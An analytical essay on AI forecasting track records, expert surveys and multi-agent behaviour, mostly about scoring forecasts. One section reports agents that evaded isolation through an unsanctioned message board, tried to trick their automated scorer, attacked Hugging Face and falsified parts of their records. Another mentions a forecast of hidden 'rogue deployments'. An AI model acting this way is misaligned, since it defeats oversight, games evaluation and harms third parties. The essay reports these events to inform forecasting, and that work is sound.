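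People had a large part in the activity on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts operating the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. A security flaw also let people post as any agent.

Li tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish human prompting from autonomous activity. The software behind the agents normally activated them at regular intervals of four hours or more, whereas a person could prompt an agent at any time. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give a ratio below 0.2, while gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 12, 0.2 and 7.5 hours have the same average but a ratio above 1.

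Li classed agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral phenomena to the first agents that posted about them and found that none came from a clearly autonomous agent. Four came from accounts that showed signs of human involvement, one followed from the site's design, and the evidence for the other was mixed.

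An accidental experiment supports the method. The site went offline for about 44 hours, and people then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. One would expect this if agents with irregular timing had more attentive owners.

But an agent could have written a post that appeared at an irregular time, and a person could have chosen the subject of one that appeared on schedule. Li also looked for promotional language and other signs of human direction in the posts, and found no significant link with timing. Li interprets this as evidence that the two measures capture different kinds of influence, but it also means that the posts' content did not confirm the classification based on timing.

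Even an agent that posts on a schedule follows instructions that a person wrote. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes Moltbook's agents as closer to programmable characters than independent actors. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that strict changes to the agents' instructions altered their behaviour overnight, but not their flattering tone and uniform vocabulary, which probably came from the underlying models.

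*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found some evidence of social behaviour. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes and objected when others broke a community's norms. Hostile early comments were followed by more conflict later in a thread. These findings are observational, so they may have other explanations. For example, an owner pleased by the upvotes might have prompted an agent to post more. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) points out that many agents reacting separately to the same popular post can look like a conversation. To rule this out, researchers would need to run the same agents without access to one another's posts.

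### The unsanctioned message board

A later episode is much stronger evidence of group behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well they could exploit flaws in software, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. In less than a week, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

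Many of these agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and were trying to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They divided the work into large projects, and one agent assigned jobs to hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

Human prompting explains much less here than on Moltbook. OpenAI had tried to prevent communication, and the investigators could read the agents' reasoning as the agents decided to cooperate. No designer had assigned the agents their roles.

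The effect of extra computing is harder to rule out. METR concludes that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, but nobody gave a single agent as much computing as the whole group had. An agent could get some information only by ending its own run, after which only other agents could use it. A single agent that kept notes across many attempts might also have been able to use that information, so the group's advantage may have depended partly on shared memory.

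The behaviour was not unique to that week. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood researcher on the team, reports OpenAI's account that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May. But this does not show how often a new batch of agents would do so. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the huge volume of records, and these agents were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of the record.

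### Controls for a claimed group effect

Suppose that a company announces that ten of its agents, working as a team, solve 62% of 200 engineering problems, while one agent solves only 40%. An evaluator runs three more arrangements and repeats all five runs five times. The averages are:

| Arrangement | Computing per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one attempt | $1 | 40% |
| One agent, ten attempts, choosing its best answer | $10 | 54% |
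| Ten agents with assigned parts, no messages | $10 | 58% |
| Ten agents with assigned parts, messages taken from other problems | $10 | 55% |
| Ten agents with assigned parts, normal messages | $10 | 62% |

The team does 22 percentage points better than a single agent making one attempt. Extra computing accounts for 14 of those points, since a single agent gains as much by making ten attempts. Dividing up the work adds 4 points, and messages between the agents add the last 4.

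The score is 7 points lower when agents receive messages from other problems instead of the normal messages, so the content of the messages does seem to matter. But irrelevant messages can distract agents, so this comparison exaggerates the benefit of communication. Comparing the normal run with the run without messages gives a fairer estimate of 4 points.

Even those 4 points are uncertain. Suppose the gain from messages in the five repetitions was 5, 9, −2, 8 and 0 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about −2 to 10, so messages may not help at all. With 20 repetitions and the same average and spread, it would run from about 2 to 6. If the developer trains the team as a whole, the evaluator should repeat the training too. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) used three training runs for each setting, because the same method can produce teams that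 collaborate in different ways.

The evaluator also needs to know what people contributed. If engineers wrote the ten roles after seeing the problems, or restarted the team whenever it got stuck, they deserve some of the credit. A complete log of human instructions would show this, and a fresh set of problems would show whether the roles work on other problems.

### Few forecasts to score

Hardly any dated forecasts about groups of agents state a probability and a rule for deciding the outcome, so there is almost no track record to assess. Tomašev and colleagues warned in December 2025 that agents might collude, about seven months before the attack on Hugging Face, but they gave no date or probability, so the warning can't be scored. The closest thing to a numerical forecast in Kim and colleagues' study is a set of predictions for newer models that they had not used to fit their formula.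 The predicted team scores on BrowseComp-Plus were off by an average of about 6 percentage points.

The scale of the Hugging Face attack surprised Cotra, one of its investigators. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that she had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately, or a group that had started from one agent. She had also assumed that they wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. Neither she nor Greenblatt cites an earlier dated forecast of such an event.

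In a new forecast at the end of August 2026, Cotra wrote that within six months (by the end of February 2027) the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", a hidden and lasting operation inside an AI company that people there do not control. The forecast gives no numerical probability. The absence of a known case would not prove it wrong, because agents might be able to set up such an operation without doing so, or might set one up that stays hidden. The forecast would be easier to score if Cotra stated a probability that a named evaluator will report, by the same deadline, that agents had kept such an operation running undetected for a week in a simulated company.

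## How forecasters have done on dated questions about AI

Forecasts about single models have a longer record than forecasts about groups of agents, but that record is still short. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Since 2021, researchers have scored a few forecasting exercises. Each had different participants and questions, so comparing average scores would not show who forecasts best, but the direction of the errors is informative.

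### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023

*AI forecasting two years in* describes forecasts that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned in 2021. He recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a site that pays people for accuracy, to predict the best scores AI systems would achieve on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks tested image and video recognition. The other two were MMLU and MATH, which consists of problems from school mathematics competitions.

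When the forecasts were made, the best system solved about 7% of the MATH problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they went as high as 52%, and wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50%. A Google model then scored 50.3% in time for the 2022 deadline, so progress that was expected to take nearly four years took less than one. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022), he concluded that progress had been much faster than predicted.

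The forecasters missed by 38 percentage points, slightly better than someone who expected the score to stay at 7%, who would have missed by 43. They were also poorly calibrated, because they gave very little probability to a score as high as the actual one. Many AI researchers would have done no better. When Steinhardt's group first published MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because its problems were far beyond what models could do.

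In July 2022 Steinhardt registered forecasts of the MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. He later compared them with forecasts from Hypermind, Metaculus and a tournament of experts and superforecasters. He and the Metaculus crowd did best, and *AI forecasting two years in* describes both as well calibrated. Two scores are too few to rank the forecasters reliably, but those who had seen the 2022 jump in scores were evidently able to predict the next year's.

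A larger exercise, the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament, had 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned it in 2019 and offered prize money. The questions covered benchmark scores, computing hardware, numbers of research papers, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

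He used a logarithmic score on which higher is better. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the range of allowed answers gets zero. The Metaculus crowd averaged 0.70 on the AI questions, compared with 2.17 on all the site's numerical questions, and beat the even spread on about 70% of the AI questions. Forecasts with longer horizons were no less accurate than those with shorter ones. Questions with more forecasters didn't get better forecasts, though every question had at least 25, and extra forecasters may add little beyond that.

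Taken together, the forecasts showed no overall bias, because two opposite errors cancelled out. The crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing hardware and the number of papers. It also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though chance could explain that. Its overestimates were often large. More outcomes fell below the 10th percentile of the forecast than between the 10th and 50th, whereas a well-calibrated forecast would have four times as many between the 10th and 50th as below the 10th.

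Some of these questions had little to do with AI. One set was about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines lacked the graphics chips that AI training relies on. The number of papers that appear in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. Prieto also points out that most questions had deadlines before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, or shortly afterwards.

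A July 2021 analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

### Superforecasters, experts and simple rules

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, tried to persuade one another and could revise their forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results.

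Four questions were about AI progress. Three of them were about scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts). The fourth was about when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, and the Brier score for that probability if it is treated as a single yes/no forecast.

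| Outcome | Superforecasters | Brier score | Experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 0.823 | 21.4% | 0.618 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 0.861 | 25% | 0.563 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 0.638 | 43.5% | 0.319 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 0.955 | 8.6% | 0.835 |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **0.819** | **24.6%** | **0.584** |

For the Olympiad, the superforecasters' Brier score is (1 − 0.023)², or 0.955, and the experts' is (1 − 0.086)², or 0.835. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts thought a gold medal almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but their Brier score is only a little better because both groups were so far from 100%. The logarithmic score, for which lower is also better, separates them more clearly, at 2.45 for the experts and 3.77 for the superforecasters.

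The poor results on these four questions are not independent. All four questions depended on how fast language models improved, so the results are closer to one large miss than to four. Superforecasters also did as well as the experts over the full set of 38 questions, which included nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public.

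The institute compared individual forecasters with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. In both groups, the typical forecaster failed to beat either algorithm. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple algorithms are hard to beat on those. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

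The participants expected far more progress in green energy than took place, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts thought $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, and experts expected 600,000, but the actual figure was about 10,000.

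The tournament was partly meant to test whether people who forecast the near future well hold different views about the distant future. If the best forecasters had all considered human extinction unlikely, for example, that would have been some reason to agree with them. But accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, so a good score in the tournament is no reason to prefer someone's view of the year 2100. Skill may still matter for long-term questions, because 38 questions measure each person's skill only roughly and a modest link could have gone undetected.

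More of the questions will have answers in 2030. One depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### A one-year forecast by people who expected fast progress

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed people on how far AI would progress by the end of 2025. Most of the 421 participants came from its newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI, machines better and cheaper than people at every task, by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. They were therefore very different from the superforecasters of 2022, and probably expected faster progress than almost anyone else.

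The research organisation Epoch AI and the survey's organisers published an analysis of the results. Two of the starting scores in the table have a second figure because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, around the time of the survey.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
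| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55%, or 72% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exact, though the RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, and the strongest models of late 2025 might have scored higher. The forecasts were too low for OSWorld and Cybench and somewhat too high for SWE-bench Verified. On all five benchmarks, they were closer than a prediction of no change would have been. On public concern, predicting no change would have been much more accurate than the median forecast.

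Participants' comments suggest why their Cybench forecasts were wrong. Some had not looked at the trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because such scores would bring more scrutiny. For SWE-bench Verified, several expected a high score because companies worked hard to raise it and benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores begin to climb. Epoch AI finds those arguments sound and has no firm explanation for why the score stopped near 81%.

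Revenue was almost twice the median forecast. A few participants may have misread the question, which was about annualised revenue, the amount a company would earn in a year at its current rate. The starting figure was also out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have brought it to only $19.2 billion.

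Participants also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger its models pose in cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI's models reached the higher level in all three areas. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), most experts in a separate study also underestimated AI's ability to help with biology. They expected it to pass a critical threshold in 2030 or later, but it had already done so in early 2025.

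Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others did, and their forecasts were slightly less accurate, though the difference could be due to chance. As in the Persuasion Tournament, short-term accuracy gave no reason to prefer either view of the long term.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the prize rules

Forecasters made a much larger error about the Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Only one of the seven had been solved by 2025. In August and September that year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, when AI would solve one of the others or substantially help to do so. According to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and about 1,000 members of the public took part. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

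The experts disagreed widely. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of them gave more than 81% for 2040, and another quarter gave less than 30%. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Those with low forecasts argued that the problems required new concepts and that AI could only apply known techniques. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about them.

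On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. He wrote that he had guided the work to the right setting and that Claude had far outpaced him near the end. The community that maintains the proof-checking language Lean verified the proof.

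Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that just before the announcement, Metaculus forecasters expected a proof in about 2035. In July they had still expected it in the 2040s. A year earlier, Metaculus had shown a date of December 2059, though only 21 people had forecast on that question. Some people don't update their forecasts for months, so the Metaculus date probably lagged behind what active forecasters believed. Mowshowitz thinks their real estimate was somewhat earlier than 2035, but still much later than 2026.

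A median date of 2035 allows some chance of a proof in 2026, so the proof alone doesn't show that the forecast was unreasonable. The long series of revisions is stronger evidence against the forecasters. If they take full account of what they know, news should be as likely to move their date later as earlier. A date that keeps moving earlier suggests that they were slow to react to progress in AI mathematics.

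LEAP's question is harder to score than it appears, because the answer depends on credible reports of a solution from the Clay Institute. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, looked up the institute's rules before he answered. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. The institute took seven years for the one earlier solution. Because of these rules, Mayland gave only a 2% chance for the end of 2027, without judging what AI could do by then. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

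On 4 December, the Clay Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement of the proof "a moment of enormous historic significance" but said that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. The institute is withholding the $1 million prize until that state is reached, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). Computer verification establishes that a proof is correct, but the institute's rules also require broad acceptance, which it says comes from understanding. That may take a while. Alpöge released the proof as code for a proof checker, not as an ordinary research paper, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026).

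The same proof could therefore make LEAP's forecasts for 2027 score very badly or very well. If a judge accepts the institute's statement of 4 December as a credible report of a solution, and a panel of five specialists judges AI's contribution substantial, the answer would be yes. The median expert's 10% would then get a Brier score of 0.81 and Mayland's 2% would get 0.96. If the judge instead waits for the institute to accept the solution under its prize rules, the answer for 2027 will be no. Those rules require a two-year wait after publication, which for a proof published after November 2026 would end in late 2028 at the earliest. The scores would then be 0.01 and 0.0004.

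The panel's 10% probably combined forecasts based on both readings of the question. Many of those with low forecasts mentioned the two-year rule, and others may never have seen it. Mayland warned that a poorly defined question may result in "100 people forecasting 100 different questions".

Another Metaculus question had an even stricter standard. Forecasters had to predict when an AI system, "operating independently", would settle a Millennium problem and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In November 2025 their median answer was June 2035. The Riemann proof would not count, because Alpöge guided the work and had not published it in a journal. A reader who saw only the date might think the forecasters had missed by nine years, although the event they were asked about had not happened.

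Surprised forecasters may also overreact. In the week after the announcement, a prediction market's implied chance that someone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, but he thinks 5% had been too low and has no strong opinion on the new price. He also thinks the market's 16% chance of a verified solution within 37 days was too high.

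### AI systems as forecasters

Researchers now compare AI systems' forecasts with people's. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested leading models on 464 Metaculus questions. The models appeared to beat the site's human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters.

A year later, the best AI systems had caught up with superforecasters on at least one test, ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on questions about events that have not yet happened. Some questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable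 from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute tested the assumption that each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these values is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but a real difference in either direction could also produce them.

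The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and the AI systems answered later questions. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty but acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the result, raised several objections in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they normally work in teams and revise often. Many of the market questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo, resemble the data questions on which AI has an advantage. The AI systems may also be copying market prices. An earlier analysis by the institute found that forecasts by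 OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

The objection that AI systems copy market prices is the most serious one for anyone who wants to use AI forecasts where no market exists. A system that repeats a good market's price will score well without adding any information. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system relied heavily on market prices and did about as well as the market. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions.

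Live contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts, since people and AI systems answer the same questions at about the same time. Metaculus has run a series of these contests between its "Pros", people with excellent records on the site, and teams that combine the best AI forecasting programs, or bots. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. Each question's score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome, so a negative score means the Pros did better.

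| Contest | Bots' average score against Pros |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| January to April 2026 | −1.3 |

The bots would score −20 if they gave a 57% chance to an outcome that the Pros gave 70%, and −1.3 if they gave it 69%. The Pros' lead in the 2026 contest, over 99 questions, was too small to distinguish from luck. But when Metaculus ranked people and bots individually, nine of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot. The result was similar in that year's Metaculus Cup, an open contest of about 50 questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that two people took the top places and an AI came third.

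Tests on past events are less reliable than tests on future events because a model may have learned the outcome in training or may find it in a search, even when researchers try to prevent this. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's results, gives this as its reason for doubting several earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters.

Parity seems to have come earlier than people expected. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the ForecastBench standard by 2028, the median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033. Those forecasts are not yet wrong, because beating the standard is harder than matching it. Superforecasters had been the most pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics but were the most optimistic about its progress in forecasting. Some of them doubted that an early win would mean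 much. One pointed out, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, that if enough AI systems take the test, some system will eventually pass by chance.

A good average score also doesn't prevent extreme mistakes. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. The logarithmic penalty for a miss at 0.05% is 7.6, about twice the superforecasters' penalty on the Olympiad. Claude had overlooked that the question itself was important evidence, because people are more likely to ask it when a proof may already exist.

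### Where forecasts were too low and where they were too high

| Type of question | Usual error | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too low | MATH in 2022; three benchmarks in the Persuasion Tournament; OSWorld and Cybench in 2025 |
| Achievements in mathematics | Too late | Olympiad gold medal; Riemann hypothesis |
| AI companies' revenue | Too low | AI Digest survey |
| Computing hardware and number of papers | Too high | Metaculus tournament |
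| Public concern about technology | Too high | AI Digest survey |
| Green hydrogen and carbon capture | Too high | Persuasion Tournament |

Most of this pattern may be because a developer can work directly on a benchmark or a mathematical problem and see at once whether a model has succeeded, while hydrogen prices and public opinion change only when many other people build, buy or change their minds. Revenue doesn't fit this explanation, because it depends on customers and still grew much faster than forecasters expected. However, the revenue evidence covers only one year, and the broader economic indicators in the Metaculus tournament came out close to the forecasts or slightly below them.

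The record gives some reason to expect higher benchmark scores than superforecasters or general panels of experts predict, but it doesn't show how much higher. The forecast for MATH in 2022 was 38 points too low, while the forecasts for 2025, from people who already expected fast progress, were nearly exact on two benchmarks and 7 points too high on another. The large underestimates also come from a few years in which language models improved unusually fast. If progress slowed, a forecaster who added 20 points to every estimate would start to overestimate scores.

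The track record is even less informative about dates beyond 2027. LEAP has collected forecasts only since June 2025, and its questions about mathematics, drug discovery and electricity use cover 2027, 2030 and 2040. Until those dates arrive, the main reason to trust the panel's long-range forecasts is who its members are.

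## How much weight to give expert surveys and well-known predictions

Journalists reporting what AI researchers expect usually cite surveys that are older and larger than LEAP. AI Impacts, a research group, ran these surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It asked people who had recently published at leading AI conferences when machines would reach various milestones, including high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

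| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences and journals covered | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| People who answered | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Critics often point to the low response rates, because people who find the subject exciting may be more likely to answer. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* (October 2025) that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. AI Impacts also paid $50 for each response, after a trial showed that payment raised the response rate (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Grace and colleagues looked up a sample of people who had not answered and found that industry researchers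 and researchers in Asia were underrepresented among those who had. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the others, so a more representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

A bigger problem is that the respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Only 7.6% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive. They also disagree more than they realise. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports a combined forecast for HLMI of 30 years among researchers who had studied in Asia and 74 years among those who had studied in North America. Yet more than half of the respondents thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher.

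### How many answers become one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the combined date is 2040, even though two of the three think HLMI will probably take longer. The published date of 2047 is therefore not the year by which half the researchers expect HLMI.

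In 2016, as in 2023, the answers depended on how AI Impacts asked the question. People asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing typically said in 40 years, while people asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years typically said 30%. Asking about occupations made a much larger difference. The median estimate was a 10% chance of HLMI within 20 years, but a 0.01% chance of full automation of labour in the same period.

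The effect is less consistent for narrower tasks. Levermore (2023) compared the two ways of asking for ten such tasks. Asking for a probability gave a later forecast for five, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two. Nobody knows which way is more accurate.

### The thirteen-year shift

The 50% date for HLMI moved one year between 2016 and 2022, and then 13 years in the 14 months to October 2023. Researchers from the two original conferences gave almost the same date as the rest, so the larger sample does not explain the change. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and people should change their forecasts when they learn something important.

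But such a large change also shows how unreliable the 2022 date was. The expected wait fell from 37 years to 24 because of a single year's news. The date for full automation was even less stable. It moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier. A survey of thousands of people can measure their average opinion precisely, but that opinion may still be wrong. Anyone who uses one of these dates should expect the next survey to move it by a decade or more.

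AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 but had not published the results when it wrote its FAQ in October 2025. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still cited 2047 as the median from the most recent large survey, a forecast that was by then more than two years old.

### Milestones that have come due

The surveys' near-term forecasts are easier to check. In 2016, AI Impacts asked when 32 narrower tasks would become feasible, meaning one of the best-resourced labs could do them within a year if it chose to. Levermore reviewed the list in February 2023 and judged that AI had achieved ten. The table shows nine of the 32, with the median forecasts from respondents who were asked for a number of years.

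| Task | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1 year | 3 years | Achieved by February 2023 |
| Sort pictures of unfamiliar objects into groups | 2 years | 4.5 years | Achieved by February 2023 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 3 years | 5 years | Achieved by February 2023 |
| Write simple Python programs | 3 years | 10 years | Achieved by February 2023 |
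| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 5 years | 10 years | Achieved by February 2023 |
| Beat the best players at new levels of *Angry Birds* | 2 years | 4 years | Not achieved by February 2023 |
| Beat the best *StarCraft II* players, seeing only the screen | 2 years | 5 years | Not achieved by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2 years | 5.5 years | Not achieved by February 2023 |
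| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 15 years | 35 years | Achieved by November 2025 |

Overall, the researchers' forecasts were fairly accurate up to 2023. Levermore estimates that they expected AI to achieve about nine of the 32 tasks by then. Eight tasks had passed the date by which the researchers gave AI a 50% chance of achieving them, and AI had achieved four of those. AI had progressed faster than expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

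Their Brier score was 0.21, only slightly better than the roughly 0.22 that someone would get by giving all 32 tasks the same 28% chance, the share of tasks the researchers expected to be achieved. Levermore's rough method probably made the researchers look slightly worse than they were, because he usually rounded their probabilities down. They did know something about which tasks were easier, since randomly swapping the dates between tasks worsened the score to 0.31.

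The forecasts for mathematics were much worse. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very hard contest for North American university students. The best human entrant had scored 90. The 2016 respondents had put the 50% date at about 2051. Those who gave probabilities instead of dates put the chance by 2026 at 5%, which gives a Brier score of 0.90.

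Later surveys had similar problems. The 2022 respondents expected AI to be able to write simple Python programs in about 2027, but Levermore judged only months later that it already could. Many respondents were apparently unaware of what existing models could do. In 2023, respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem. They also expected HLMI to arrive before AI could solve the mathematical problem, which is inconsistent because HLMI includes every task. The Riemann hypothesis was proved three years later, though the proof does not quite meet the survey's wording, which allows no further human input, because a mathematician guided the work.

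This record gives some reason to use the surveys as a rough guide to the next five years, but much less reason to trust forecast dates two or three decades away.

### LEAP's dates and the AAAI survey

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel how likely it was that most members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. Asked when this would happen if it did, the experts gave a median of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

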